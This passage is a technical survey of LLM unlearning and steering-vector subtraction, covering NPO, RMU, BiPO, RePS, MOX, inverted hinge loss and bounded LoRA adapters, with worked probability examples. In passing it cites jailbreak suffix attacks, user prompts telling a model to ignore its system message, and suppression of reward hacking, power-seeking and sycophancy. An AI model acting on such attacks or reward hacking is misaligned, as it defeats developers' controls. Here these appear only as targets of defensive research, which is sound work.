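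In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how unlearned models answer questions about the forgotten subject. They count a model as honest if it admits that it doesn't know and keeps to that answer when asked again. They group NPO and SimNPO with gradient ascent, and in their tests NPO did about as badly as GradDiff. Zephyr-7B-beta answered 1,591 general-knowledge questions correctly before unlearning but only 53 after either NPO or GradDiff, and it no longer followed instructions in any of the test cases. The identical scores suggest that both unlearned models had stopped responding to the questions. After SimNPO, the model still answered 1,332 correctly.

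Gu and colleagues downloaded the trained NPO models instead of tuning the method themselves, and their paper shares an author with Fan and colleagues' paper. The similar MMLU scores in the two papers may therefore come from the same model.

Gu and colleagues also ran a test that adds a fifth option, "I don't know", to each biology question. On a second model, with 8 billion weights, NPO left accuracy on the original questions at 28%. The model picked the fifth option 71% of the time, and did so just as often when they replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. It therefore probably wasn't picking "I don't know" because it had forgotten the subject. Before NPO, the model had picked "I don't know" 12% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 2% of the time.

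When the extra option was placed at random among the five positions, the model trained with NPO chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, about what random guessing would give. Its earlier choices had depended on the option's position, not its meaning. The probabilities for the first token of the answer were also extremely concentrated, often on rare or irrelevant tokens, as the squeezing effect predicts.

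Their theoretical explanation is wrong, however. By their own formula, given above, NPO's loss falls to zero as the unwanted text becomes unlikely, whereas they argue that it grows without bound, as it does in gradient ascent. A better explanation is that although the loss is bounded, its push fades very slowly when $\beta$ is small.

Another unlearning method, RMU, did much less damage on the same task. It trains the model to move its activations on the forget set toward a random vector. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, RMU lowered MMLU accuracy only from 59% to 57%, while accuracy on the biology questions fell to 32%. They attribute the difference to RMU changing only three of the model's layers, whereas NPO and SimNPO trained all of them.

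## Learning the unwanted behavior and then subtracting it

NPO still lowers the probability of unwanted text, though more and more slowly. A developer can instead train a steering vector, or a copy of the model, to produce the unwanted behavior, and then subtract whatever the training added. Meek and colleagues, by contrast, trained their vector directly to make hacking sentences unlikely.

The training step uses the ordinary loss, which is stable because its push of $1-p$ shrinks as the text's probability $p$ rises. The subtraction can still break the model, because the developer multiplies the learned change by a strength $\alpha$ that the loss doesn't limit. Trying several values of $\alpha$ takes no further training, so the developer can look for the value at which the model starts to break.

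### What subtraction does to the probabilities

Suppose a developer trains the model to write "Historical" in the sentence about Carmen Montenegro's genre, moving the four logits directly with a learning rate of 1 as before. Five steps raise the word's logit by 0.93 and lower those of "Romance", "Fantasy" and "Poetry" by 0.59, 0.27 and 0.07. Multiplying these changes by $\alpha$ and subtracting them from the original logits gives:

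| | Historical (unwanted) | Romance | Fantasy | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Subtracted, α = 1 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Subtracted, α = 3.8 | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Subtracted, α = 8 | 0.00002 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

When subtraction lowers the probability of "Historical" to 0.01, "Romance" has a probability of 0.87, compared with 0.93 under gradient ascent and 0.66 in the ideal case. Subtraction concentrates probability on "Romance" a little less than gradient ascent does because the subtracted amounts are fixed, while gradient ascent pushes "Romance" up harder as it becomes likelier. Subtraction still concentrates probability on "Romance", and does so more at higher strengths.

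In the simplified steering-vector model from the section on gradient ascent, the probability of "Romance" also rises in an unrelated sentence, from 0.001 to 0.009 at a strength of 3.8 and to 0.10 at a strength of 8.

These figures assume that each logit changes in proportion to $\alpha$. In a real network that is roughly true only for small changes, so subtracting a vector may not have the opposite effect of adding it.

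### Vectors trained only to produce a concept

Wu and colleagues trained vectors to bring a concept into a model's answers, whatever the question. In one training example for online gambling, the prompt is a request for minor houses in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the answer compares them to slot machines and roulette chips. In the simplest version, which they call the language-modeling objective, they use the ordinary loss to train the vector to make such answers likely while it is in place. To suppress the concept, they apply the trained vector with a negative $\alpha$.

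This version never lowers the probability of any text directly. It also never subtracts the vector during training, so training can't correct a vector that works only when added. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) shows that some directions that correctly separate texts with a concept from texts without it suppress the concept when added to the activations. Training on gambling answers rules out this inversion when the vector is added, but doesn't test what happens when it is subtracted.

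### BiPO, which trains both signs

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, trained both signs with bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO). Each example has a question $q$, a response $r_T$ that shows the target behavior and a response $r_O$ that shows the opposite. BiPO adapts the loss of direct preference optimization, but it adjusts a vector $v$ and leaves the weights alone. The reference model is the same model without the vector. The loss depends on a gap:

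$$\Delta(v) = \ln\frac{\pi_v(r_T|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_T|q)} - \ln\frac{\pi_v(r_O|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_O|q)}$$

where $\pi_v$ gives the probabilities with the vector in place. The gap is positive if the vector has helped the target response more than the opposite one. At each step, BiPO draws a sign $d$ at random, either $1$ or $-1$, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BiPO}} = -\ln\sigma\big(d\,\beta\,\Delta(dv)\big)$$

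When $d$ is 1, the model runs with $v$ and training favors the target response. When $d$ is −1, the model runs with $-v$ and training favors the opposite response. The reversed vector therefore gets half of the training. However, each step makes one of the two responses less likely relative to the other, so BiPO only partly avoids lowering probabilities.

For $d = 1$, the push on the gap is

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{BiPO}}}{\partial \Delta}\right| = \frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

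which shrinks toward zero as the gap widens. The loss can't go below zero, but it reaches zero only for an infinite gap, so there is no stopping point. The gap has no upper limit because its two halves behave differently. The target response can't become more likely than a probability of 1, so its half soon runs out of room. The opposite response can become less and less likely forever. Late in training, then, BiPO can widen the gap only as gradient ascent would, with a fading weight.

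How quickly the weight fades depends on $\beta$. Wu and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ in their BiPO runs. With that setting, the weight falls to a fifth of its initial size when the gap reaches 22, which means the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of $e^{22}$.

Cao and colleagues tested subtracting vectors from Llama-2-7B-chat. In one test, they trained a vector to make the model answer malicious questions, then subtracted it. Attacks that add a specially optimized string of text to such questions worked 16% of the time on the original model and 0% of the time after the subtraction. In another test, subtraction lowered the model's average score for power-seeking answers from 1.67 to 1.2 on a scale from 1 to 4.

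They also checked for side effects with 30 questions from each MMLU subject. Accuracy was 45.9% with no vector subtracted and between 45.4% and 46.0% with any one of four vectors subtracted. But MMLU is multiple-choice, so the scores are weak evidence that the model can still write or work through a problem.

### RePS and its "null" operation

Wu and colleagues argue that BiPO keeps the steered model too close to the reference model. The original model would hardly ever bring gambling into an answer about fantasy novels, so the vector has to move the model a long way. Suppose the gambling answer starts with an NLL of 110 and the plain answer with 50. If training brings the gambling answer down to 50 as well, the two are equally likely, and the gap between them has changed by 60 relative to the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push from the loss has by then fallen to about 1/200 of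 its initial size.

Their replacement, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the division by the reference model's probabilities. For a concept answer $y^c$ and a plain answer $y$, it uses two gaps:

$$\Delta^+ = \beta^+\,\frac{\ln \pi_{+}(y^c|x)}{|y^c|} - \frac{\ln \pi_{+}(y|x)}{|y|}, \qquad \Delta^- = \beta^-\,\frac{\ln \pi_{0}(y|x)}{|y|} - \frac{\ln \pi_{0}(y^c|x)}{|y^c|}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RePS}} = -\ln\sigma(\Delta^+) - \ln\sigma(\Delta^-)$$

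Here $\pi_+$ is the model with the vector added at a random positive strength, $\pi_0$ is the model under the null operation described below, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in $y$. The scaling terms compare how likely the unsteered model finds the two answers:

$$\beta^+ = \max\big(\ln \pi(y|x) - \ln \pi(y^c|x),\, 1\big), \qquad \beta^- = \max\big(\ln \pi(y^c|x) - \ln \pi(y|x),\, 1\big)$$

RePS therefore uses the original model only to set these fixed weights. In the example, $\beta^+$ is 60, so the loss pushes 60 times as hard on the gambling answer's average token as on the plain answer's. If both answers have 100 tokens, $\Delta^+$ starts at −65.5, where the sigmoid gives the example its full weight. The weight is still above 0.99 when the gambling answer's average NLL has dropped to 0.1 per token. So in the positive direction, RePS is close to ordinary training on the concept text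 with a small penalty on plain text. That may be why Wu and colleagues found that its vectors pointed in nearly the same directions as those from the language-modeling objective.

For the negative direction, RePS replaces $-v$ with an operation that only removes what is already there:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\max(0,\ h \cdot w)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Here $h$ is the activations and $w$ is the vector. This is the cap that Meek and colleagues used, with a threshold of zero. Plain subtraction can push the activations far past zero, into a range where the model may never have operated.

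But the null operation affects only training. To measure suppression, Wu and colleagues subtracted the trained vector by applying it with a negative strength, so their results are evidence about subtraction.

### How AxBench scores steering and suppression

The RePS experiments use the *AxBench* benchmark (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which has 500 concepts for each layer it tests. For each concept, the model answers ten instructions that did not appear in training, once at every strength on a fixed list. Five of the instructions are used to choose the best strength, and the other five to compute the score.

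A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

For suppression, Wu and colleagues had another model rewrite the instructions so that they call for the concept, and replaced the concept score $s$ with $2-s$. Gibberish doesn't mention gambling, so it earns the full 2 points for the concept. But it gets 0 for following the instruction and for fluency, and 0 overall, so a method can't score well by destroying the model's ability to write.

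The table shows results for steering vectors on Google's Gemma models. Higher scores are always better. "LM" is the language-modeling objective, and "Prompt" means the developer just asks for the concept, or forbids it, in the system message.

| Model and layer | Steering: BiPO | Steering: LM | Steering: RePS | Steering: Prompt | Suppression: LM | Suppression: RePS | Suppression: Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
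| 2B, layer 10 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 | 0.698 | 1.211 | 1.205 | 1.397 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 | 0.731 | 0.936 | 0.929 | 1.396 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.075 | 1.154 | 1.100 | 1.447 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 | 1.072 | 0.862 | 0.834 | 1.431 |
| 12B, layer 22 | – | 1.219 | 1.230 | 1.486 | 0.912 | 1.035 | 1.297 |
| 27B, layer 24 | – | 1.228 | 1.269 | 1.547 | 0.940 | 1.031 | 1.258 |

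BiPO added concepts to the smaller models so poorly that Wu and colleagues left it out of their tests on the larger ones, and they didn't measure how well it suppresses concepts. Its poor scores are compatible with Cao and colleagues' results, because power-seeking answers are much closer to what a chat model already writes than a list of noble houses that mentions slot machines. A vector can therefore work on them while keeping the model's output close to the reference model's.

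RePS was better than the language-modeling objective at adding concepts in every setting. At suppressing them, it was slightly worse in the four settings with smaller models and better by 0.12 and 0.09 in the two with larger models. Repeated runs of the same setting differed by up to 0.05, and each figure comes from one random seed, so most of the differences on the smaller models could be chance. A vector trained without examples of suppression suppressed concepts about as well as one trained to both add and suppress them. The 12B and 27B results cover only 100 concepts and come from a newer generation of Gemma, so model size may not explain why RePS did better at suppression on the larger models.

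Telling the model not to mention the concept beat both vectors in every row. Prompts no longer did better when the user told the model to ignore its system message. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules that a program can check, such as including at least four hashtags, and a developer's prompt that forbade following them. On the 27B model, the prompt scored 0.275, the language-modeling vector 0.700 and the RePS vector 0.734. Meek and colleagues' test of prompts against reward hacking lacked this comparison with a steered model.

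Subtraction suppressed emojis, exclamation marks and answers in a particular language, but had much less effect on the past tense, the passive voice and blank lines between paragraphs. Wu and colleagues suggest that the vector learns more from rules that are far from the model's normal output. The $1-p$ push supports this, since text to which the model already gives high probability produces little gradient. This is a problem for the method, because developers mostly want to suppress what a model already does.

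### Damage outside the prompts that ask for the concept

The suppression score covers only prompts that call for the concept, so it can't detect harm to other abilities. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this harm for vectors that add concepts, using short versions of MMLU and of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and averaging over 50 concepts. On Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 8.6% with language-modeling vectors and to 4.2% with vectors trained on the kind of preference loss that RePS uses. Prompting for the concept lowered it only to 88.6%. Adding the vector at just four prompt tokens, during both training and use, kept accuracy at 67% to 68%.

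The vectors had AxBench scores of 0.82 and 0.89 on that model, among the best for steering, so a good AxBench score doesn't guarantee that a model can still do arithmetic. Part of the decline in arithmetic comes from the task itself, because a model that must bring gambling into every answer will reason worse about arithmetic problems. Subtracting a vector doesn't require this, so it may do less harm.

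Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, did test subtraction, mostly with changes to the weights. They worked with three traits (evil, hallucination and sycophancy) in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each method they picked the strength that brought out the trait most while the model stayed coherent, then flipped the sign and prompted the model to show the trait. One of the methods, contrastive weight steering, trains one copy of the model to show the trait and another to show its opposite, and uses the difference between their weights. It gave these results:

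| Model and trait | Trait score, no edit | Trait score, subtracted | GSM8K, no edit | GSM8K, added | GSM8K, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 1.6 | 77.1 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 36.1 | 0.3 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 24.9 | 77.1 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 63.8 | 74.6 |
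| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 5.8 | 78.5 | 63.8 | 80.4 |

Adding the evil change to Qwen barely affected its arithmetic, but subtracting the same change at the same strength ruined it. With Qwen's sycophancy change, the addition did the harm. So a developer can't assume that subtracting a change is safe because adding it was. Testing only on MMLU would also have missed the worst cases. The subtraction that left Llama with 0.3% accuracy on GSM8K only lowered its MMLU accuracy from 68% to 64%.

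Perin and colleagues also tried the pure form of this approach, which subtracts a task vector, the difference between the original weights and those of one copy trained to show the trait. This never lowered the GSM8K score by more than 1.8 points, but it left trait scores between 9 and 34. Contrastive weight steering left lower trait scores in all six cases. Neither method's strength was tuned for subtraction, so a better choice might reduce the damage and strengthen the suppression.

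Subtracting several task vectors at once is riskier. With all three subtracted from Llama, GSM8K accuracy dropped to 33%, and the hallucination score was 45, higher than the 26 it reached when only the hallucination vector was subtracted. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that control robots. Subtracting one vector cut success on its target task to 0% and left a control task at 100%, but subtracting several at full strength also cut the control task to 0%. At half strength, the robots could still do the control task, but they also completed the target tasks 15% to 40% of the time.

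### MOX, which memorizes the forget set first

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, applied the idea to unlearning with a method they call model extrapolation (MOX). They train a copy of the model to memorize the forget set even better than before, with a penalty that keeps its predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mem}} = \text{NLL on the forget set} + \text{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big) \text{ on the retain set}$$

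The reference model is the model before unlearning. If its weights are $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and those of the memorizing copy are $\theta_{\text{mem}}$, the unlearned model has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{for}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ref}} - \theta_{\text{mem}})$$

If memorization raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, subtracting that change with a strength of 4 gives 0.50 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.42. Huang and colleagues prove that training the memorizing copy converges without collapse. For the extrapolated model, they assume that the network is approximately linear near its current weights.

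They tested MOX on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, apparently on the 2-author task, and scored each model after the last epoch. At a strength of 4, forget quality was 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, compared with 0.014 for gradient ascent and 0.007 for NPO. Utility was 0.650, slightly above the original model's 0.635. At a strength of 8, forget quality fell to 0.032. This is weak evidence that MOX prevents collapse, because gradient ascent kept a utility of 0.633 in the same test. NPO's forget quality was also far below the nearly perfect result Zhang and colleagues reported on 2 authors, though they used the best epoch of each run.

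The gains may be small because the model already gives the forget set's answers a probability of about 0.99, so the memorizing copy has little to learn about the facts. That would also explain why MOX needs a strength as high as 4.

MUSE is a harder benchmark, in which the model has to forget BBC news articles. The scores below measure how closely the model reproduces those articles, and how well it answers questions about them and about the articles it should keep.

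| Method | Reproduces forgotten articles | Answers about forgotten articles | Answers about kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Plain task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |
| MOX, α = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| MOX, α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
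| MOX, α = 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |

Gradient ascent and NPO destroyed the model, while MOX at a strength of 4 removed nearly all knowledge of the forgotten articles and kept the rest. The comparison gives MOX an advantage because it trains on the retain set, and gradient ascent and NPO, as Huang and colleagues define them, don't. GradDiff also trains on the retain set, but it lost half of the knowledge it should have kept.

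At a strength of 4, MOX also far overshoots the goal of behaving like a model that never saw the articles. It scores 1.6 on questions about them, while such a model scores 33.1. A strength of 1 comes much closer to that model on both forgetting scores. A developer who only wants the model to forget the articles might still prefer a strength of 4.

Huang and colleagues found that MOX changes the weights in a direction similar to NPO's, so MOX's advantage over NPO may come from the retain penalty and from how far it moves the weights. It is harder to explain why MOX also forgets more than the plain task vector. At a strength of 1, the two methods use the same subtraction and differ only in MOX's KL penalty during training. That penalty keeps the model's outputs on the retain set close to the original's, which shouldn't make it forget more, so the experiments probably also differed in how long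 the memorizing copies trained or in how strongly the researchers subtracted the resulting weight changes.

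## Inverted hinge loss and limits on the intervention itself

Gradient ascent, unlikelihood loss and NPO push one token down, and the model's existing probabilities determine which tokens gain. Inverted hinge loss also pushes one replacement up: whichever other token the model currently finds most likely. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, proposed it for unlearning. For an unwanted token $y$ and its strongest rival $v$, the loss is

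$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IHL}} = 1 + p_y - p_v$$

Inverted hinge loss is named after the hinge loss used to train classifiers, $\max(0, 1-m)$, where $m$ is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. Hinge loss has zero gradient once $m$ exceeds 1. In the inverted version, $m$ is the probability of the most likely other token minus the probability of the unwanted token. This difference can reach 1 only if the other token has all the probability, so although the loss is bounded between 0 and 2, training never reaches the flat part of the hinge, where it would stop.

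### Three objections to gradient ascent

Cha and colleagues designed the inverted hinge loss to fix three faults they found in gradient ascent. First, gradient ascent lowers the unwanted token's logit but also raises every other logit in the vocabulary, which they call gradient spread and consider inefficient when the vocabulary is large. Second, its loss is unbounded. Third, it keeps updating on every sequence although some need far fewer updates than others, which they say degrades the model's writing.

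The results in the section on gradient ascent support the last two objections. The objection about gradient spread is weaker, because the upward push on each token equals its probability, so a one-in-a-million word gets a push of only one in a million. A developer who wants targeted suppression should also prefer the probability taken from the suppressed word to be spread among the plausible alternatives. Ideally, in the sentence about Carmen Montenegro's genre, "Romance", "Fantasy" and "Poetry" would keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

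*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, criticizes gradient ascent because it doesn't specify what the model should write instead. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) extends this criticism to NPO. It notes that a text's probability can fall because a few alternatives gain all the lost probability, because that probability spreads over many alternatives, or because the model's predictions get worse in general. Inverted hinge loss does specify a replacement, but it's always the most likely alternative token, whether or not that token is a good choice.

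### Where the probability ends up

The derivatives for the unwanted token $y$, the rival $v$ and any other token $j$ are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_y} = p_y(1 - p_y + p_v), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v} = -p_v(1 - p_v + p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = p_j(p_v - p_y)$$

The last formula is from the paper's appendix. The main text prints it with an extra −1, but under softmax the gradients with respect to the logits must add up to zero, and they do so only without the −1.

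At first, the loss pushes "Historical" down with a force of 0.35 and "Romance" up with 0.30, while "Fantasy" and "Poetry" get small upward pushes of 0.04 and 0.01. Once "Romance" overtakes "Historical", the last derivative changes sign, so training starts to push "Fantasy" and "Poetry" down too. When "Historical" is at 0.01 and the other words are at their ideal values, the push on "Historical" has faded to about 0.017, but the loss still pushes "Romance" up with 0.23, "Fantasy" down with 0.17 and "Poetry" down with 0.04. Cha and colleagues present this reversal as a benefit because it keeps irrelevant tokens from rising, but it also lowers every sensible alternative except the most likely one.

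Applying these pushes directly to the four logits, with a learning rate of 1 as before, gives:

| Step | Historical (unwanted) | Romance | Fantasy | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.087 | 0.84 | 0.055 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.94 | 0.026 | 0.007 |
| 23 | 0.010 | 0.98 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

When inverted hinge loss has reduced "Historical" to a probability of 0.01, "Romance" is at 0.98 and "Fantasy" at 0.011. At the same level of suppression, gradient ascent and unlikelihood loss leave them at about 0.93 and 0.05, so inverted hinge loss distorts the remaining probabilities more than either. The loss reaches its minimum of zero only when the replacement has a probability of 1.

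*SAUL* (2026), a later unlearning method, uses the same difference between the two probabilities to define when a model gets a token wrong, which is as soon as another token becomes more likely. In the example, "Romance" becomes more likely than "Historical" at the second step, by 0.48 to 0.39. A model that always picks the most likely word would avoid "Historical" from then on. A model that samples its words needs further suppression, but most of the later force goes into making "Romance" more certain.

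Whether a confident replacement is acceptable depends on what the developer wants. It may be harmless in a memorized passage, where any fluent continuation will do. In the TOFU task, it turns a correct statement about an author into a confident false one, whereas a model that never learned about the author would be unsure. When the unwanted text is a habit, the second-ranked word may express the same habit, as when a coding model about to write "hardcode" ranks "special-case" second.

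Cha and colleagues trained weights, not steering vectors. In the simplified model of an added vector from the section on gradient ascent, inverted hinge loss raises the probability of "Romance" in an unrelated sentence from 0.001 to about 0.024 by the time the probability of "Historical" reaches 0.01. Unlikelihood loss raises it to 0.013.

### The LoRA experiments

Cha and colleagues tested the loss on GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, all small by 2024 standards. The forget sets came from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, a collection of 20,000 passages that are easy to extract from pretrained models. For each run they drew 32 passages of 200 tokens, and they averaged the results over five draws. The retain set was Wikipedia text.

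They stopped training once the model recalled the passages no better than text it had never seen, or after 20 epochs. To measure recall, they counted how many ten-token sequences from the original appeared in the model's continuation, and how often the memorized token was the model's top choice. Because training never continued long after the model stopped recalling the passages, the results don't test the slow drift toward certainty in the table above.

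The next table gives perplexity on general text afterwards, where lower is better. The LoRA adapters have a rank of 16. Every run with inverted hinge loss also used a retain loss, as GradDiff does.

| Model | Before unlearning | GradDiff, LoRA | Inverted hinge, LoRA | Inverted hinge, LoRA with FILA | Inverted hinge, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 17.8 | 129.4 | 32.9 | 24.0 | 18.1 |
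| 1.3B | 11.5 | 31.8 | 14.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| 2.7B | 10.4 | 61.1 | 22.2 | 16.0 | 10.7 |

Inverted hinge loss did much less damage than GradDiff in every LoRA run, and almost none when all the weights were trained. But it was slow with LoRA. On the 1.3B model, the LoRA runs used all 20 epochs on average, and the memorized token was still the top choice 44.6% of the time, compared with about 30% after training all the weights with the same loss. Cha and colleagues attribute this to the adapter's low rank and random starting values. The loss itself may also contribute. For a token with probability 0.99 and a single competitor, the gradient pushing it down is only 0.02, so training starts almost as slowly as it does with gradient ascent.

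The proposed remedy, FILA, chooses better starting values for the adapter. It measures which weights matter much more for the forget set than for the retain set, moves a low-rank approximation of those weights into the adapter, and subtracts that approximation from the frozen weights so that the model's behavior doesn't change at first. On the 1.3B model, this cut training with inverted hinge loss from 20 epochs to 13. FILA also sped up GradDiff, but on the two larger models it made GradDiff's perplexity worse.

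They also ran the TOFU benchmark with Phi-1.5B and Llama-2-7B. With inverted hinge loss, model utility hardly changed, but the models forgot slowly without FILA. With FILA, Llama-2-7B sometimes forgot too much on the 20-author task. Forget quality peaked and then fell with further training, as one would expect from a loss with no stopping point.

### How later comparisons rate the loss

*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) compares inverted hinge loss with other methods on TOFU. It takes most of the competing results from Cha and colleagues rather than from new runs. The table shows results for Phi-1.5B with 20 authors to forget. FILA used a rank-4 adapter.

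| Method | Forget quality | Average truth ratio, forgotten authors | Utility | ROUGE-L, remaining authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| GradDiff | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Inverted hinge | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Inverted hinge with FILA | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

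Inverted hinge loss kept the model's utility, but by TOFU's measure the model forgot nothing. ROUGE-L on the forgotten authors fell from 0.93 to 0.53, so its answers did change. But the truth ratio barely moved, which means the relative likelihood of true and false answers was about the same as before. This fits how the loss works, since training replaces the exact words of the stored answer with the next most likely words, while the truth ratio uses a paraphrase of that answer.

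Garg and colleagues list the third and fourth rows as full fine-tuning, but these are presumably LoRA runs too, because the corresponding figures in their other tables change with the adapter's rank. More capacity helped. With FILA, forget quality on Phi-1.5B rose to 0.02 at a rank of 32, and on Llama-2-7B a rank of 4 was enough to reach 0.295, with no loss of utility.

Researchers still use inverted hinge loss. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares LoRA methods under GradDiff's loss and inverted hinge loss, and requires every method to keep at least 95% of the original model's utility.

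### Bounding the adapter and leaving the loss alone

A developer can also keep an unbounded loss and limit what it can do to the model. Garg and colleagues first prove why gradient ascent needs such a limit. The NLL of an unwanted token can grow forever only if some rival token's logit exceeds its own by an ever-larger margin. The logits are the product of the last weight matrix and the activations that enter it. If the activations stay bounded, the matrix has to grow without limit, and if they don't, the gradient becomes arbitrarily large at some steps.

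Their fix changes the LoRA formula. In place of $W_0 + BA$, the adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \phi(BA)$$

where $\phi$ acts on each entry separately and is either the tanh function or $\sin(100x)$. No entry of the correction can then go beyond 1 or −1, however far training pushes $A$ and $B$. They apply this only to the network's feedforward layers, because in their tests the weights grew much faster there than in the attention layers. The loss is GradDiff with ordinary cross-entropy, the same one that fails with plain LoRA.

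Over 1,000 training steps on Phi-1.5B, gradient size reached about 100,000 with plain LoRA but stayed between 10 and 100 with the sine. On the 20-author task, GradDiff with plain LoRA ended with a utility of 0.28 and a forget quality of about $10^{-15}$. With the sine, utility stayed at 0.52 and forget quality was 0.94.

The utility result is believable, but the forget quality of 0.94 isn't. The same table gives this model an average truth ratio of 0.48, identical to the original model's and far from the 0.63 of a model trained without those authors. Averages that far apart should fail the test behind forget quality, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Repeating the experiment five times gave an average of 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so 0.94 wasn't typical. For Llama-3.1-70B, the paper's text gives 0.85 to 0.92, but its table gives 0.42 to 0.48.

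Their comparison of different functions $\phi$ is more informative about what a bound does:

| Function applied to the adapter | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (no upper limit) | 0.00005 | 0.02 |
| Clipping to between −1.5 and 1.5 | 0.018 | 0.35 |
| Sigmoid | 0.025 | 0.47 |
| Tanh | 0.024 | 0.48 |
| Sine | 0.94 | 0.52 |

Every bounded version kept much more utility than the unbounded one, but only the sine passed the usual forget-quality threshold of 0.05. (Their main results give 0.34 for tanh, another mismatch.) The sine therefore does more than impose a limit. Garg and colleagues note that it turns the low-rank product into a matrix of much higher rank. It is also 100 times steeper than tanh near zero, so small changes in $A$ and $B$ have large effects. The limit is loose, since the entries of a trained weight matrix are usually a few hundredths or smaller.

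With the sine in place, the choice of loss made almost no difference. Over five runs, inverted hinge loss reached an average forget quality of 0.73 and gradient ascent 0.72, both with a utility of 0.52.

On the MUSE news articles, the bounded adapter didn't prevent the model from losing knowledge it was meant to keep. Llama-2-7B's score on questions about the retained articles fell from 55.2 to 42.1, while its score on the forgotten ones fell to 5.2, far below that of a model that never saw them. MOX, from the previous section, kept nearly all of the retained knowledge on the same test while forgetting even more.

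### Limiting the change in output probabilities

Capping weights or a steering vector's length limits the output only indirectly, since the same change may matter little after one prompt and a lot after another. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) limits the output probabilities themselves. The method steers a model toward or away from honesty by slightly rotating and rescaling its weight matrices, with a strength of 1 for one direction and −1 for the other. It learns from 800 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they tell the model it is honest or dishonest. The main loss rewards activation shifts in opposite directions for the two strengths.

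For the limit, Clark compares the steered model's next-token probabilities $p$ with those of the unsteered model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, using the total variation distance:

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|p_i - p_{\text{ref},i}\right|, \qquad \theta = 0.3\sqrt{H + 0.1}$$

TV is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. The budget $\theta$ depends on $H$, the entropy of the unsteered prediction, which measures how uncertain the model is. For the Montenegro sentence, $H$ is 0.85 and the budget is 0.29. For a token the model is completely sure of, the budget is 0.095. Within the budget there is no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty is

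$$-\lambda \ln\left(1 - \frac{\text{TV} - \theta}{1 - \theta}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty becomes infinite only when TV reaches 1, so training can exceed the budget if the main loss gains enough from it. To combine the penalties from different tokens, Clark uses a smooth version of the maximum, so that one badly disturbed token can't disappear in an average.

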